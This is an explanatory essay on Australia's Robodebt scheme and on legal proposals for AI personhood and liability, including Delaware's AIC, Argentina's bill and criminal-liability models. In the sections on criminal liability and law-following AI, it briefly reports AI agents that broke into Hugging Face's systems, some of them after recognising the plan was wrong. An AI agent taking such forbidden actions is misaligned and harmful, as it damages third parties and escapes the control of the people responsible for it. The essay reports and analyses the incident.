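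The same calculation would be right for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but they are less likely to need benefits for part of a year. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the Royal Commission, writes on Austaxpolicy that the method is particularly unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

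Answering the letter might not have helped the warehouse worker. The website showed people their employer's name and the total, and asked whether the information was correct. His was, so he might well have confirmed it, and the system would then have averaged the total without warning him. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to charge 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

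### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

The government had compared welfare and tax records for years before Robodebt, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to review a file. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the mismatch, the officer could require the employer to say what it had paid and when. Officers sometimes used averaging, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the result matched their real income.

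Under Robodebt, no officer phoned the warehouse worker's employer, who could have confirmed within minutes that the worker had left halfway through the year. The department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would have to reply online, and it told its officers to send callers to the website. The Royal Commission found that during the online phase there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

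The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate, officers would have needed about 43 years to review them. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, enough to contact everyone in about 43 weeks.

This was possible because recipients now had to do the investigating. Someone who claims a debt normally has to prove it, but Robodebt's recipients had to prove they did not owe one. They needed payslips that could be five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Letters also went to addresses people had left years before. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to charge most people by averaging.

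Officials defended averaging as a last resort, based on the best evidence available when a recipient supplied nothing. The argument has some appeal, since an agency can't let people keep overpayments just by ignoring its letters. But the department still had the power to ask employers, so the average was only the cheapest evidence available. It also wasn't evidence of whether a recipient had earned money while on benefits, which was the question that mattered. The warehouse worker's annual total of $26,000 doesn't show when he earned it.

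Putting people back in the process would not have been enough to fix Robodebt. In the department's 2015 manual version, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. BTW Media, a technology news site, notes that later versions of the scheme also involved more staff. Researchers who study whether reviewers catch a computer's errors usually assume that the reviewer is free to correct them, but a conscientious officer who followed Robodebt's rules would have approved the warehouse worker's debt.

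### A saving without a law

Robodebt began as a way to save money. The government had promised to reduce debt, and its 2015 budget included welfare measures that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. That forecast depended on using as few staff as possible and assumed that the unexamined files contained large overpayments, although the old reviews had probably already found most of the money.

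The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, Human Services told ministers in a document that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

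By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the government would assess income the same way as before. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The Royal Commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had really changed, since it still covered the same 866,857 cases and promised almost the same savings.

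A bill to allow averaging would have had to change the rules for benefits that people had received and spent years earlier. Ministers could have argued for that in Parliament, but they would have met strong opposition. Leaving averaging out of the proposal avoided that debate. It also meant that the ministers on the committee could approve the scheme without knowing how it worked, because the paper in front of them did not describe the method.

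The officials and ministers responsible for the scheme then had several chances to stop it.

| Date | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, told the minister that averaging was producing wrong debts | Defended the scheme and criticised those who complained |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, asked whether averaging was lawful | Gave him new in-house advice in favour of it and a false explanation of the 2014 advice |
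| By mid-2018 | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had cancelled debts because averaging did not prove them | Corrected those cases, did not appeal and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz gave draft advice that averaging was not permitted | Never had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advised that there was no legal basis for a debt that a woman named Masterton was challenging in court | Recalculated her debt as zero, then sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |
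| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior legal officer, advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Announced in November that it would stop |

The department's response to its tribunal defeats was particularly effective at keeping the scheme going. It could have appealed to a higher tier of the tribunal to have the law on averaging clarified. Instead, it accepted each defeat and lost only the debt in dispute. Other recipients could not easily learn of the decisions because the tribunal did not publish them. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 also helped the scheme continue, because it found that the system followed the legislation, and ministers cited it for the next two years.

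A bank that rarely tests its trading software may be able to say it did not know what the software was doing. Robodebt shows that an institution can also have the knowledge on file and keep it from anyone who would have to act on it. Leaving advice in draft helps with this, because officials can then say they never received final advice.

### Who paid and who was punished

The scheme ended because another recipient, Amato, sued in the Federal Court. The government settled in November 2019 and agreed to a declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. The calculation was unlawful whoever performed it, so the court did not have to answer the question raised in *Pintarich*, whether a notice that no official had thought about was a decision.

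Recipients had meanwhile started a class action. In May 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised the government that it was bound to lose, the government said it would refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia’s Robodebt scheme*, it returned $746 million to 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.75 billion. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* puts the number of people pursued at 526,000, which would include those who had not yet paid anything, and reports that the scheme cost the government $565.2 million overall instead of saving $1.7 billion.

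The class action settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and brought recipients a further $112 million in compensation. More than half the recipients got less than $300 and a quarter got less than $50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021, he called the scheme a massive failure of public administration, but thought it was more likely a blunder than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The class action's lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million.

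Money could not repair all of the harm. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of young men who had killed themselves after the department raised debts against them, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

Holding individuals responsible took much longer. The Royal Commission criticised several ministers by name. According to the Goulburn Post, it found that Alan Tudge had used the media to discourage criticism of the scheme, and that Christian Porter should at least have told his department to show him any legal advice it had. The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. One was Morrison, whom the Royal Commission accused of knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

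The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate. It reversed that decision after an inspector found that its head should not have been involved because of a close association with one of the six. The Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison welcomed the result and said it cleared him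 of misleading Cabinet.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face a criminal trial on these findings. The watchdog decides on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A prosecutor also could not use the key admissions that witnesses made during the investigation. A separate public service inquiry had ended in September 2024 with fines and demotions but no dismissals.

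Robodebt left far more evidence about people's states of mind than most of the other cases. Both findings of corruption depend on what an official intended, but those intentions concerned a budget proposal and a reply to an investigator. Officials probably formed no intentions about particular recipients during the online phase. An inquiry that looked only for someone who had wrongly decided the warehouse worker's case would have found nobody, although the people who had decided how to treat everyone in his position were easy to name.

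### Policy written in code or bought from a supplier

The American law professor Danielle Citron described the general problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Before an American agency makes a new binding rule, it must normally publish a draft and consider public comments. Programmers who turn existing rules into code have to interpret them, and they sometimes get them wrong. Because the code then decides who gets benefits, a mistake works like a new rule that never went through that process. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, and some people lost medical cover or food assistance they were legally entitled to.

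Citron would prohibit agencies from automating a policy that has not gone through the proper procedure, unless it leaves no room for discretion. Citron would also have agencies publish their code, test it regularly and keep records that show which rules the computer applied.

Robodebt fits the argument well in one respect. Parliament had made benefits depend on actual fortnightly income, and the software applied a rule that Parliament had never passed. But Colorado's errors were mostly accidental, whereas Australian officials knew the rule conflicted with the statute. Better testing would have caught some of Robodebt's technical faults, such as counting the same earnings twice when employers' names did not match, but not income averaging, which the system was designed to do.

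Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger extended the argument to machine learning in *Procurement as Policy* (2019). Governments buy many of these systems from private companies, under purchasing rules meant to get value for money. Officials may therefore adopt the supplier's choices about what to predict and which errors to tolerate without noticing that these are policy questions. For example, one fraud detection program might flag 5,000 claimants, of whom 500 committed fraud, while another flags 600, of whom 300 did. The first catches 200 more people but wrongly flags 4,500 instead of 300. A purchasing department could choose between them by comparing prices, even though a legislature might want to debate the choice.

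Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to make such choices through the procedures they use for other policies, with expert advice and public participation, and to buy systems whose assumptions staff can see and challenge. Robodebt suggests that building a system in-house is no protection, since the department's own employees came up with the scheme and kept its main assumption out of the Cabinet proposal.

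One difficulty with both arguments is that code contains thousands of small choices, and an agency could not hold a public consultation on each. A reasonable test is whether the choice would count as policy if it appeared in the staff manual. An instruction to assume that people earned the same amount every fortnight unless they proved otherwise would clearly count, while the format of a date would not.

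### The case for automating

Defenders of automation can reply that human officials are often inconsistent too. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared American immigration judges who heard similar asylum cases. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another judge in the same building to 88%. No legislature chose that policy either, and an applicant who lost before the stricter judge would have struggled to prove that the judge's identity was the reason. A program would at least treat the same file the same way each time, and anyone with access to its rules could check them for bias.

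The Royal Commission accepted much of this. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes its view that automated systems can offer "improved consistency, accuracy and transparency" when governments use them well. The end of Robodebt supports the point about consistency. Because the department used one method for everyone, a single court declaration undermined hundreds of thousands of debts. If a thousand officers had misjudged their files in different ways, the recipients would probably have had to challenge their debts separately.

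But consistency also let one mistake reach all of those people. Under the old reviews, an officer who doubted a debt could ring the recipient before charging them. Robodebt's business rules did not allow this, and the Royal Commission called the system "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Automation also did not make the policy visible, because the public can inspect a computer's rules only if the agency publishes them. Debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could not tell that the department had averaged their income.

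The case for automation is strongest where the agency's data can settle the legal question, as ASIC's register of business names can. Annual tax data could not show what the warehouse worker earned in a particular fortnight. The old system had sensibly used that data to choose whose records to check. Robodebt went wrong when the government began using it to determine what people had earned each fortnight.

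### Reforms since the Royal Commission

Some of the most relevant reforms concern what officials tell Cabinet and the Ombudsman, rather than how they use computers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that question go to Cabinet ministers with the proposal. It also recommended that officials have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. These changes address the two deceptions. An official could still lie, but could no longer hide income averaging from Cabinet just by leaving out the legal advice.

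Progress on automation itself has been slower. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. Under that framework, agencies would tell people when they use automation, explain it in plain language, give them a clear way to seek review, and publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. The Commission also suggested a body to monitor and audit such systems.

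The government agreed in 2023 to consider a framework for automated decision-making, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports. A consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). The framework was still only a plan in July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission's report, when the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on developing it (Pollock 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

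Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess a system's risks, explain its decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable. The bill would also prohibit unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, stop agencies from automating discretionary judgments. The ban on unlawful automation alone would not have prevented Robodebt, which was already unlawful. A duty to explain each decision might have done more, because a letter stating that the department had divided a year's pay by 26 would have shown recipients at once what was wrong.

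A narrower rule, in privacy law, will take effect on 10 December 2026. It will require agencies and many companies to say in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use for significant decisions. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, consulted on this duty in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). The rule will help journalists and researchers find out where agencies use automation. It would have helped the warehouse worker less, because a general statement that a department uses tax data does not show what the department does with it.

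Agencies have continued to automate since. The health department has had to use a tool since November 2025 that sets older people's level of funded care from information that human assessors collect. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Ombudsman was investigating complaints about the tool by April. In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that it would resume some of its most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of software errors and failures to apply the law properly. The department says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving its guidance and training. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports critics saying that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

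Terry Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural reasons why governments adopt such schemes. The savings target is one such reason. A future government could publish its algorithm, obtain sound legal advice and persuade Parliament to make averaging lawful. The warehouse worker would then owe $5,850 under a properly made policy, which he could best oppose by voting.

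## Proposals to make AI a legal person, and laws that forbid it

The Robodebt inquiry could at least name the people who had chosen the policy. When nobody chose what a machine did, some lawyers would let the victim sue the machine or a company that it runs, and others would prosecute the machine. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate, so an AI system might get some of them and not others.

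### Electronic persons

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people harmed by robots. One was to eventually give the most sophisticated autonomous robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Others were compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

Waltermann describes a gap in German contract law that electronic personhood might fill. A software agent has no legal capacity, so it can't be liable for breaking a contract. If the agent's operator shows that the operator broke no duty, the other party bears the loss. But an electronic person could pay only if it had money, which would have to come from its owner or maker, or from earnings they let it keep. The law could instead require the owner or maker to pay or take out insurance.

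More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU has since extended product liability to software. Under a directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, people harmed by a defective program can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness.

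### Companies with nobody in them

In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that software could already control a legal person. His method used a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, write most of its rules. Someone forms an LLC, adopts an agreement that the company will do whatever a program decides, gives the company some money and resigns as its only member. The program then controls a company that can own property and sue. *Human Indignity* (2018) notes that Bayern also described how the program could form more companies and put other programs in charge of them.

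The weak point is the founder's resignation, because under the model statute that many states follow, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern thought the founder could override this rule in the agreement, or have two LLCs own each other. Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, replied that courts would be unlikely to accept such a reading. Under Delaware's statute, an LLC with no members also normally dissolves unless somebody takes the last member's place.

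The dispute matters less than it seems, because the founder doesn't have to resign. Remaining the owner in name only and letting a program run everything achieves nearly the same result with much less legal risk. A court could still ask whether that owner had been careless, which it could hardly do if there were no owner.

### Delaware's AI company

Delaware, where many American companies are registered, may create a new legal entity called an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which would be managed by an AI agent and owned by a single person or company. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. John Nay's company leads the partnership developing the plan, and he co-wrote *The Phantom Agent*, which proposes that courts attribute intentions to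 AI systems without making them legal persons. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a registered company with its own money gives victims a clear party to sue, and that a ban would push the activity offshore. AICs would operate only in a supervised trial lasting 30 months.

Under the Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), courts would presume that an AIC knows any fact its agent holds or "can derive from the structure, abilities, and training of the AI Agent". They would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. This is close to what Ayres and Balkin proposed.

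If an AIC had sold the ether in *Quoine*, the court would have presumed that the company knew the price was absurd, because the program could have compared it with the market. The court would not have needed to ask what Boonen was thinking. But "can derive" is broad. A model trained on much of the internet might be able to work out that a supplier's director once went bankrupt abroad, even if nothing in the deal prompted it to. The company could presumably rebut the presumption, but only by proving that its model could not have worked this out.

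The presumption of intent would probably not work in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge can't tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. An AIC whose program taught itself to spoof might therefore be as hard to convict as the bank.

The AIC's owner would not normally have to pay its debts. The owner would lose that protection by using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or by letting it do business the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose. Protection against claims that the AIC was merely the owner's agent or instrument would also require the AIC to have had enough capital when the harm occurred.

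*Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) cites Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity as part of a pattern in which companies blame the machine for harm but claim free-speech protection for its output. If the airline had run the chatbot through an AIC, it could have made that argument truthfully. California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI might not have helped the customer, because the airline would have been blaming another company. He could still have argued that the airline had been careless about its own website.

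However, the draft also requires the owner to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC with $200,000 causes $3 million of damage. Its debts now exceed its assets, so the owner has to put in more money. Read literally, the duty could make the owner cover the whole loss, which would leave the owner little protection. The owner would argue that the bill makes only the AIC liable for its debts. A state representative told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that legislators would not consider the proposal until next year, so they have time to settle the point.

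### What Argentina has proposed

President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill on AI-run companies at the end of May 2026, according to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026). The bill is more accurately described as giving legal personality to companies that AI systems run, although some news reports say it gives legal personality to AI.

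Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that the proposed companies could own assets and sign contracts without human shareholders. But even the most autonomous version would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Early creditors could sue the promoter, but someone harmed five years later might be able to sue only the company.

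The Senate revived the bill in committee in August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Later that month, after objections, the government decided to change its rules on automated companies (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026). It was still a bill in late September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) said it would turn the country into a laboratory of artificial impunity. According to Diario Judicial (2026), the hardest legal question is how to attribute will and responsibility to a business with no human operators, which Delaware's draft at least tries to answer.

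### Charging the machine with a crime

In 2010 the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy set out three models of criminal liability for AI:

- **Perpetration through another:** A person uses the AI system to commit a crime, as an adult might send a small child to steal. The person is guilty and the system is an innocent tool.
- **Natural and probable consequence:** Nobody planned the crime, but the programmer or user should have foreseen it. Someone who was only careless is guilty only of an offence that carelessness can satisfy. Someone who was using the system for a different crime may also be guilty of the unplanned one.
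- **Direct liability:** The system is itself guilty if it performed the act and had the knowledge or intention that the offence requires. Any guilty humans remain guilty too.

As far as anyone has shown, nobody at OpenAI wanted the Hugging Face break-in, so perpetration through another would not cover it. The second model would not help much, because carelessness is not enough for the federal hacking offences. Only direct liability would give a prosecutor a defendant. Some agents had described their plan as hacking, and Hallevy thinks criminal law requires only the mental elements listed in the offence, not an evil character.

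The difficulty with convicting an AI is how to sentence it. Hallevy suggests deleting the system in place of execution and taking it out of service in place of prison. OpenAI could do either to one of its models without a trial, and could start another copy the next day.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch take seriously the idea of convicting AI systems of crimes, but ultimately reject it. They consider cases where an AI system does something that would be a crime for a person, but no human behind it is guilty. A conviction might show victims that the state condemns what happened, and the cost to the AI's owner might make developers more careful. They don't think the lack of a human mind rules out a conviction, because courts already attribute guilty minds to companies.

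But they thought the drawbacks too serious. People might respect criminal law less if courts convicted things that cannot understand a verdict, and machines that could be prosecuted might next acquire rights. They preferred modest changes to the law on people. One was to have the owner or developer of each system name in advance a "responsible person", who could be punished for failing in defined duties of supervision. This would have filled the gap in the Hugging Face case, but a company might choose a junior employee with no power to stop a test. That employee would be in much the same position as Vasquez, with less chance than she had of preventing the harm.

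### Duties without personhood

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes instead that developers build agents that refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when their users tell them to. The proposal is meant to prevent AI "henchmen", agents so loyal that they would break the law whenever it helped the person they work for. A human employee may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent trained only to obey has neither reason to refuse.

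The law would impose duties on the agents directly, without giving them rights or property. Since nobody can usefully fine an agent, enforcement would mostly come before any harm. A government might, for example, refuse to let an agent do certain official work until its developer had shown that it reliably obeys the law.

This avoids the shield problem, because it creates no new person to sue instead of the company. It also gives courts a standard for judging the agent's conduct even when no human formed an intention. But telling an agent what the law requires isn't enough. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently recognised that the plan was wrong, and the attack still went ahead.

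The law can also be unclear. An agent working on Robodebt in 2017 would have found that some government lawyers doubted averaging was lawful while others defended it. Agencies would find an agent useless if it refused whenever lawyers disagreed, but Robodebt would have continued if the agent accepted the latest advice. The proposal works best for clear prohibitions, such as those on breaking into computers, and developers can also test those most easily.

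### A hundred small companies

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against electronic persons in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They warned that people would use robots as liability shields, and that a robot might violate someone's rights without being able to compensate them. They cited as a precedent the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to support the price of tin. After it ran out of money in 1985, its creditors sued the member governments in the English courts and lost, because the council was a separate legal person.

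Waltermann points out that a well-written law could also hold the humans responsible. But investors usually want a separate company so that they don't have to pay its debts.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has modelled the effects of making AI entities legal persons, in a paper summarised by Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI companies would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide one business among many of them, each with little money.

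Suppose an owner runs 100 AI agents and has $5 million to put behind them. Each agent has a 1% chance a year of causing $1 million of damage. A safety check costs $2,000 a year per agent and halves the risk, which prevents $5,000 of expected damage. The check is clearly worth buying, but whether the owner buys it depends on how many companies there are:

| Structure | Capital per company | Owner's loss from one accident | Victim's unpaid loss | Owner's yearly saving per agent from the check | Does the owner buy it? |
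|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company with 100 agents | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | About $5,000 | Yes |
| 20 companies with five agents each | $250,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 | About $1,200 | No |
| 100 companies with one agent each | $50,000 | $50,000 | $950,000 | $250 | No |

The owner's investment is $5 million in every row. Requiring each company to hold $50,000 would make no difference. With one agent per company, each company would have to hold $400,000 before the check paid for itself. The middle row illustrates another of Zucca's findings, that most of the shield remains even when each company has several agents.

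Zucca would therefore add up liability across all the companies that one owner controls. This works if accidents happen separately. But the agents may all run on the same model, so one defect could make them all fail together. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the expected damage is the same as before, but it comes as a single $100 million loss. Even the undivided company could pay only $5 million of it.

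The model's developer then has the most power to prevent the loss. Suppose that $300,000 of extra testing a year would halve the chance of the shared failure. If the developer had to pay the $95 million that the owner can't, testing would save it $475,000 a year on average, so it would test. If it had to pay only 5% of the $95 million, it would save $23,750 a year and would not do the testing. Zucca takes the 5% from the rules for securitisations, in which a lender sells on its loans but must keep a small part of the risk.

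The usual capital rule from insurance would not solve this either. It requires a company to hold enough money to survive a year with 99.5% probability. A company could comply without holding anything for a shared failure that has a 0.4% chance per year, and it would gain nothing under the rule by making that failure rarer.

Delaware's draft deals with part of the problem. A committee must approve each AIC, applicants must prove they have enough capital themselves, and one AIC cannot own another. The draft protects only the owner from debts, so a victim could still sue the developer under ordinary law.

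### The "rights monster" and the replies

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose giving AI either the personhood that humans have by nature or the kind that companies have as a practical device. They argue that the first requires a lasting, unified consciousness, which they think current systems almost certainly lack. They oppose the second because they think granting AI almost any rights would lead to more, until machine-run corporations had taken power from humans. They recommend that natural persons control AI systems, and that the systems be registered and keep decision records that people can read in court.

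The prediction about rights is hard to assess. Companies have gained many rights over the centuries but still can't vote. But people run companies and limit what they do. Brakel (2026) adds in *Should AIs be people too?* that developers can copy an AI system thousands of times overnight. The article was written for the Future of Life Institute, of which Aguirre is president. Human control of companies is a weaker safeguard, though, if one director signs for a thousand of them.

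Supporters reply that companies already separate liability from human intent, and *Beyond Personhood* argues that legal personhood has historically served practical goals rather than reflecting moral agency. These are good replies to the view that a legal person must have a mind, but they don't address the objection from Bryson and her co-authors, which is about money.

Personhood might also help to identify who is responsible for an AI system's actions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", registered companies that would be responsible for everything an AI system did under their identity, even if it exceeded its authority. This could help when a thousand agents from unknown sources attack a server. But a register could also identify who is responsible without protecting the owners, whereas A-corps would give their owners limited liability by default. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026)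 objects that courts already struggle with the abuse of limited liability, although they can make owners pay in cases of fraud.

The other reply is to require capital or insurance. Insurance is probably better for ordinary accidents, because an insurer can charge more for a dangerous agent and refuse to cover a reckless owner. It is less reliable when a defect makes thousands of agents fail on the same day, because the claims may bankrupt the insurer. Governments can also require insurance without creating a new legal person, as Britain does for self-driving cars. The main remaining argument for personhood is that it encourages investment, which would be more convincing if its supporters explained why victims should bear part of the risk.

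### States that say no

Hoel and Aguirre count at least four American states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. Three of these laws are several years old:

| State | Year | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | AI, along with animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects, "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | 2023 | The general legal definition of "person" excludes AI, environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects |
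| Utah | 2024 | Government bodies may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, animals, plants, land, bodies of water and other things |

The lists suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns to give rights to rivers and animals as about software. The bans seem to reflect public opinion. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

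These laws stop a court from treating a chatbot as a defendant, but they don't specify which human or company should pay for what it did. They also don't clearly prevent software from running a company, because the company, not the software, is then the legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further and bar AI systems from serving as a company's director or manager.

The draft Delaware bill counts an AIC's AI manager as a "person" for some purposes. Utah's law forbids its courts to recognise the manager as a person, but they could probably still let the company sue.
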